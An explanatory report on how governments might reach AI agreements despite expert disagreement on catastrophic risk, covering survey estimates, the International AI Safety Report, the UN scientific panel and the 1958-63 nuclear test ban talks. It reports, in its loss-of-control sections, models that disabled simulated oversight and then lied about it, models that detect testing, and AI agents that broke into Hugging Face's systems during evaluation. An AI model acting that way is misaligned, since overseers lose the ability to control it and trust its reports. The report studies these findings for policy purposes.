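# Routes to international AI agreements without expert consensus on catastrophic risk

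## What the experts disagree about and what an agreement requires

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how they, or the companies they regulate, will build, test or use AI systems. It can be a binding treaty, a joint declaration or an arrangement for a telephone line between two defence ministries. Many proposals for such agreements respond to catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. For example, a small group might use AI to develop a biological weapon, or an AI system might pursue goals that its makers did not intend and resist correction. National law can deal with only part of this risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that a country that regulates dangerous systems at home may still be at risk if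 other countries do not.

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no record for estimating how likely one is, and qualified people reach very different conclusions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. There is no expert consensus on this question, meaning broad agreement among qualified researchers on a stated claim. Governments can wait for consensus and perhaps act too late, or act early on thin evidence, a choice the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". They can also look for agreements that do not depend on settling the question.

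### How far apart the estimates are

The usual reference point is an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, was still using the survey's answers as the human baseline in November 2026. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half answered 5% or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to more than three times the median.

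Experts' estimates depend on how the question is worded. Another 661 respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These figures are inconsistent with the estimates for AI advances in general, because loss of control is only one way those advances might lead to extinction and cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment with a larger effect, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing example odds of rare events, such as death by lightning.

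A common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. Katja Grace, who led it, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that a few alarmed people produced the number, but it does not show that the number is a good forecast. Grace and colleagues saw signs that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters.

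A different audience can give an answer ten times higher. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a version of the same question to people attending Soares's Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% band. These people had chosen to attend, and Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

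In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work polled its attendees. The 59 who allowed publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. People who work on these dangers can be expected to give high figures, and critics objected that the guest list favoured one circle of thinkers. It is more surprising that the answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of that spread came from differences in how people understood the terms. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and did not assume that such a future would be bad.

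The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 with about 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and more than 300 experts, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as computer scientists, economists and technologists. In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median forecasts but not the number of experts who answered. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly, which means systems that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The chances by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. Experts therefore probably disagree about the danger partly because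 they disagree about how capable AI will become. In their written reasons, panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before deaths reached 10% of the population.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate threshold. It reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries rated risks anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons (the country count is from MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)). The study defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage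 on a civilisational scale to things such as democratic norms. The specialists gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%. LEAP's 1% for the same year does not contradict this, because it concerns deaths in the hundreds of millions.

The Delphi study is more useful for what its panel agreed on. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. For most risks, the panel reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI have a high or primary responsibility for addressing them, and it gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings. It also widely agreed that AI users and the general public are the most exposed. But when the experts each named their three greatest concerns, no risk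 appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

### Why qualified people differ

Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience, about a tenth of those emailed, and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw future AI as an agent that may develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those who saw AI as a tool also knew less of the safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", research on supervising systems more capable than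 their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the arguments. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's own experiment is somewhat at odds with the first explanation, because respondents' opinions barely moved after they read a short passage, which in some cases warned directly about advanced AI. Safety researchers, the most important group for this question, made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship.

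If the disagreement rests on different ideas of what AI is, more reading and discussion may not resolve it quickly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similarly wide gap between concerned experts, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. Views also change slowly on their own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of 264 panellists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast of AI's impact on society, on a ten-level scale, even though AI had advanced a great deal in the nine months between forecasts.

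### Hazard, probability and remedy

The surveys show different levels of agreement on whether a hazard exists, how probable it is and what would reduce it. Experts agree most that the hazard exists. In Field's sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them. There is almost no agreement on how probable the hazard is.

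Whether experts agree on a remedy depends on how much it would require giving up. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which would require little sacrifice. They split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress, with 35% saying they would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future with slower progress, 38% with faster progress and 27% with the current speed. Slowing down would also mean giving up some benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists associated rapid progress with a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The Delphi experts agreed that "pragmatic" mitigations would make all 24 risks less severe, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the term vague and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

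A little arithmetic shows why the price matters so much. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and that a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. The measure is worth its cost to a government when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*rH*).

Suppose one government puts *p* at 2% and another puts it at 25%. If the measure costs a thousandth of *rH*, the threshold is 0.1% and both should accept it, without having to settle which of them is right. If it costs a tenth of *rH*, the threshold is 10% and only the second government should accept. Two governments with the same *p* can also disagree about *r*, for instance because one expects its rivals to cheat. No government actually decides this way, and nobody knows how to put a value on *H*, but the same reasoning applies to rougher judgements.

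Different agreements therefore require the parties to share different beliefs. An agreement to study a danger requires only the shared view that it might exist. A hotline requires the parties to fear an accident or a misreading, but it takes so little effort to set up that they don't have to settle how likely one is. Under a cap on the capability of AI systems, the parties would give up much more, so each has to find the danger probable enough to justify the sacrifice, and all of them have to believe that the cap would work. Parties that promise to act later, if certain evidence appears, can disagree about *p* today as long as they agree on what observation would change their minds and what they would then do.

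They do not need the same reasons either. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how parties can agree on what to do while having different reasons for doing it. People can support protecting endangered species, for example, because they value nature for its own sake or because they hope for new medicines. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021), which addresses the dispute between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on its long-term dangers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the case of critics in the first camp, who say that talk of extinction distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on selected policies that serve both, without trying to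 resolve their underlying dispute. Their proposal concerned researchers, and rival states have more to lose from a bad agreement. Such an agreement is also vulnerable to new evidence, which can remove one party's reason for keeping it but not the other's.

### Six routes and four tests

The proposals for reaching agreement without consensus on the overall risk fall into six routes:

- Governments can endorse narrow shared findings, which are limited factual claims that experts accept even though they disagree about the overall risk.
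- They can agree on a joint investigation and study the disputed danger together before deciding what to do about it.
- They can agree that the danger is uncertain and adopt a precaution clause, a treaty provision that allows or requires action although the scientific evidence is incomplete.
- They can adopt confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises, which lower the risk of accident or misreading between rivals without limiting their capabilities.
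- They can make if-then commitments, promising now to take a stated action if a trigger, meaning a specified observation or test result, appears later.
- They can start from harms that AI already causes and leave catastrophe for later.

Arms control, environmental treaties, trade law and public health offer precedents for several of these routes, and AI diplomacy now has a short record of its own. An agreement is more useful as a precedent if experts still disagreed when governments signed it, because a treaty signed after scientists had converged is no evidence that governments can agree without expert consensus. It should also have changed someone's behaviour, since governments readily promise what they already do or were about to do anyway. Finally, it should have lasted, preferably through a crisis between the parties or a change of government in one of them.

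The last test is whether an agreement led to stronger rules. Opinion is divided on whether modest agreements generally do. Supporters expect them to build the trust, data and institutions that stricter rules need. Sceptics fear that governments will use them to claim they have acted, reducing the pressure to do more. An agreement can still be worthwhile if it doesn't lead to stronger rules. For example, a hotline that prevents an accidental war has served its purpose even if no treaty follows.

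## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments that disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may still accept narrower claims, such as that AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Two sources now provide governments with such findings. The International AI Safety Report has had two editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel.

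### How experts write the Report

World leaders asked for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the meeting that also produced the Bletchley Declaration on AI's risks. A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, an Expert Advisory Panel, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the panel. More than 100 experts contributed in all.

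The governments' nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, and the chair had ultimate responsibility for the text. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its findings without committing to any response. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it. Experts from many countries wrote and checked the findings, but no government has formally agreed to them, so they are "shared" only in a limited sense.

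### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues side with neither group, describing loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Their chapter on loss of control gives no probabilities and does not indicate how many experts hold each view. It also leaves out the median estimate of 10% that AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave for human extinction or disempowerment through loss of control.

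The chapter is more informative about why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues divide the question of whether an AI system could escape control into three parts that researchers can study separately. The system would need capabilities that could undermine human oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it enough access to do harm.

The evidence on capabilities up to December 2025 was mixed. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous capabilities. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, still lost track of long tasks. They could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing identity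 checks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

On propensity, the International AI Safety Report describes how training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report found insufficient evidence to tell whether faults like this will become dangerous as systems improve. People have the most direct control over deployment. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

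The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence on some other risks as robust, particularly on AI-generated media and cybersecurity. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The firmest finding on biological weapons is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains uncertain how far the difficulty of obtaining materials would still stop a novice. People who disagree about the overall danger can accept both points.

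### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the Report to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting, which may mean acting too late. The dilemma arises because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, which can become entrenched.

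The International AI Safety Report traces the dilemma to two causes. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Second, companies keep much of what they know to themselves, including their training data and some results of their own safety tests. Commercial competition and slow legislation make both problems worse.

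Governments can use laws to narrow the information gap, although only research can fill the scientific gaps. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, such as safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. These cost far less than limits on AI development, so by the arithmetic of the previous section, even a government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely could find them worthwhile. They also leave governments better informed when they consider stricter rules. The dilemma remains, however, because a danger that appears suddenly may be preceded by few reportable incidents.

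The UN panel has adopted the term, citing the Report, but the summary of its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. A later passage adds that governments acting now would have insufficient scientific grounding. Neither passage says explicitly, as Bengio and colleagues do, that premature rules may themselves do harm, and a government wary of regulation would probably notice the difference.

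### The UN panel and the votes on it

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create both the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the General Assembly established the panel by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The panel's main task, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, is to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year, which it presents to the Dialogue. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel would be of little help to two rival powers that feared each other's military AI, because the resolution restricts it to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

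UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 members, who were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

The General Assembly often makes appointments like these without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members are not in the count. The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia all voted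 in favour. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel's creation but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Neither country was disputing a scientific claim about AI, so governments can oppose a scientific body over who runs it or who sits on it, even when its findings are modest.

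The United States has also stepped back from the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. In 2026 the US government commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed. It has not made clear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally. China voted for the UN panel and nominated an expert to the Report's advisory panel, where Russia has no nominee.

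The US government's absence matters because, by the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15%. American experts still contribute to both projects. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are from the United States, as are several of the Report's writers and most of the largest companies that reviewed it. Both projects have survived the loss of their most important government, but any agreement based on their findings would need to regain its support.

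The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN planned the Dialogue as a discussion among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

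### Two accounts of catastrophic risk

The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of the 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Despite its varied membership, the panel sounds more worried than Bengio's writing team. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also says that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that they sometimes do not.

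The UN panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, yet its preliminary report does not set out the dispute over whether catastrophic loss of control is plausible. The report lists several questions on which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on productivity and how much it helps non-state actors misuse biology, but loss of control is not among them. The International AI Safety Report is more useful to a government that wants to know how contested the danger is, though neither report estimates the probability of loss of control.

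At the launch, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This statement doesn't specify a probability, so a government can accept it whether it puts the risk at 0.1% or 50%. For the same reason, it gives little guidance on what to do. Governments allow many things that science cannot guarantee are safe, and they cannot determine how much to give up to reduce the risk from the lack of a guarantee alone.

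In September the panel had an actual incident to assess. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement of its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Report had divided the question into essentially the same three parts seven months earlier, so the incident could change what experts accepted about each part without settling the dispute about catastrophe. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

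However, the two bodies define loss of control differently. The panel applies the term whenever people are unable to "reliably" steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach would not qualify under their stricter definition, because people stopped it. Whether it meets the panel's definition depends on what "reliably" means. Two governments could both say they want to prevent loss of control but have very different events in mind, which would matter a great deal if a treaty used the phrase.

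Agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio leads both, two of the Report's senior advisers (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) sit on the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Report repeatedly. A government that distrusted one would have some reason to distrust the other.

### What governments have done with the findings

The work of both bodies goes directly to diplomatic meetings. The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 Report presented it as a contribution to India's AI Impact Summit that February. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue by mandate. On 23 September, two days after the panel released its brief, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and he called for licensing the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears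 AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel could not recommend licensing, because its mandate is non-prescriptive.

It is harder to trace a finding from there to a rule. Bengio and colleagues list several instruments that appeared after the first edition, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a reporting framework from the G7 group of advanced economies. These instruments deal with many of the same problems as the Report, such as how to test models and report incidents, but Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the Report caused them. Regulators could have reached the same measures from the research that the Report summarises. The evidence that either body has changed a government's behaviour is therefore weak so far, although the UN panel's members began their terms only in February 2026.

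Experts have also agreed, more narrowly, on what to investigate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the assessment of loss-of-control risk. People who think the risk is negligible can support that research as readily as people who fear it, since both can expect the results to confirm their view.

### Objections to scientific assessments

Governments cannot edit the text that either body produces, which guards against the vague, unobjectionable language that consensus documents are often criticized for. The panel's strong language suggests that this design works. But it also leaves governments less committed to the results, because a government that only nominated an adviser can leave quietly, while one that approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to disown. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global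 Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientific assessments need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

Better reporting of disagreement might help with both. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain urged its members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. They could also publish how many members accept each important claim, much as the Delphi study described earlier measured how closely its specialists agreed on each risk. Dissenters would then have less reason to weaken the text, and governments could see which findings were solid.

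Assessments also go out of date quickly. The 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would be roughly three to eight times as long by the next annual edition. Both bodies have responded by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued two interim updates between the first and second editions, and the UN panel produced its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months.

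Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and critics soon attacked its framing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined corporate liability. This is not entirely fair, because the panel described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it called the way companies train AI agents the graver concern, and that choice matters for policy. If training methods are at fault, the natural responses are research and limits on training, whereas existing liability law may be enough if the company was careless. A body that makes no recommendations can still favour one policy over another through the incidents it selects and the causes it emphasises.

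Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's lack of transparency, and others have questioned its independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These links do not show that any finding is wrong, but they give a government that dislikes a finding an easy reason to reject it. This is a serious weakness because the panel can only persuade.

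Although these reports are non-binding by design, many governments need them. Most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models, the UN panel notes, and 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. An independent assessment gives their diplomats a basis for judging what the leading powers and companies tell them, which would be valuable even if no treaty followed.

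The reply is less convincing for the United States and China, which have plenty of experts of their own. Findings might influence the two countries more if they answered a question that a negotiation depended on, such as whether one country could verify that another was keeping to a limit on AI training. Nobody has yet asked either body such a question. Their mandates are to survey AI risks in general, whereas the 1958 Conference of Experts met to work out whether a nuclear test ban could be monitored.

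## The nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

In 1958, scientists met in Geneva to determine whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, thought that an agreed answer might lead to a ban on all tests. No such ban followed, and by the end of 1959 American and Soviet scientists were accusing one another of distorting data. In 1963 the three governments instead banned the tests that spread radioactive fallout, which the public already feared, and left out the underground tests on which the scientists could not agree.

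### The Conference of Experts

In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth traces the idea of technical talks to a deadlock that had lasted since 1946. The United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the controls in advance. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May. Within the American government, Eisenhower tended to favour a test ban and the Defense Department opposed one, but both could accept a study limited to how to detect tests.

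According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets saw the study as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while the Americans saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August. A joint team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Of the three American delegates, Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately supported one, and Barth describes the chairman, James Fisk, as neutral. The Western members attended as individual experts, but the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, that the Soviets spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop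 if the conference succeeded. The Western side refused, and the talks were mostly technical from then on.

The experts agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Explosions deep underground were harder to identify, because only seismic waves escape and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had one method of telling the two apart, known as "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, whereas in an earthquake the ground should drop first at some of them. The method required a clear signal at five or more stations, and weak signals are clear only nearby. The number of monitoring stations, or "control posts", therefore depended on the smallest explosion governments wanted to detect.

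American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT, or about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb). Fedorov had proposed 100 to 110 posts. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which both sides accepted. This network would identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. The rest might need on-site inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

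The Soviets also agreed to flights over their territory to collect debris, using Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board. Scoville took this as proof that they wanted an agreement enough to give way to a sound technical case. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to stop American tests for a year once talks began. The three powers then suspended testing for almost three years, with none of the control posts in place. The narrow finding thus helped change what governments did, although the Soviet Union had already announced its own halt in March.

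But the experts had not settled whether inspections would be automatic or would need the inspected country's consent. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller complained that the experts had also ignored deliberate cheating. Their only data on underground nuclear explosions came from one American test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of September 1957.

### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first motion was harder to read. By late December, American seismologists had concluded that what the experts had said about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. American negotiators told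 the Soviets of this conclusion on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the conference.

Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the weaker the signal from a bomb of a given size, the more earthquakes had to be ruled out. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, compared with the conference's estimate of 20 to 100.

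For months the Soviets refused to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in November and December 1959, they disagreed about how to convert an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *M*. As Barth reports, the Americans used

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

and the Soviets used

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but different magnitudes for small explosions. By the American formula, a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65, and by the Soviet one, 4.2. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year to exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets expected 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

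Part of the gap came from decisions about which readings to trust. The Soviets excluded readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Richards and Zavales consider this one of the more substantive Soviet criticisms, but the Americans insisted on using every reading and accused the Soviets of discarding valid data. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. The official records contain no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement. The data were probably uncertain enough that honest people could read them in the way that suited their governments.

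At the same meeting, the Americans presented a theory about how to hide a test. Scientists at RAND, an American research organisation, had calculated that if a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. The seismic signal could then be up to 300 times weaker, so even a 300-kiloton explosion might escape detection. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban, defended the theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed one. Bethe later wrote that the Soviets seemed stunned, because the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets dismissed the theory as speculation.

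The theory was sound in principle, but the danger was smaller than it first appeared. An American panel had already judged that a cavity would probably reduce a bomb's apparent yield about tenfold, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 also indicated a factor below 300. Digging the cavity was also difficult. In 1962 the United States planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though it did not have to keep the work secret.

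With so many earthquakes to rule out, the negotiators increasingly argued about inspections. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons, and to hold about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March, provided that everyone also paused smaller tests. But they feared that inspectors would be spies, and wanted the number of inspections to be a political decision.

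| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No number given |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Early 1962 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | Still required for a full ban | None |

The American figures came from a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained that 60 such events a year would require 12 inspections and 100 would require 20. By August 1962, new research had lowered the estimate for the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more. On Dean's ratio this would justify only two or three inspections, which is what Khrushchev offered in December. The United States had by then dropped the 4.75 threshold, so American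 officials could count smaller events and still defend a higher number. But the gap between three inspections and eight was small compared with the uncertainty about the number of unidentified events.

A misunderstanding made things worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had already offered two to four inspections. President Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

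American advisers had been much too pessimistic. Romney had said that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists could see that the true number was about zero. They had learned to compare the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a similar earthquake. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

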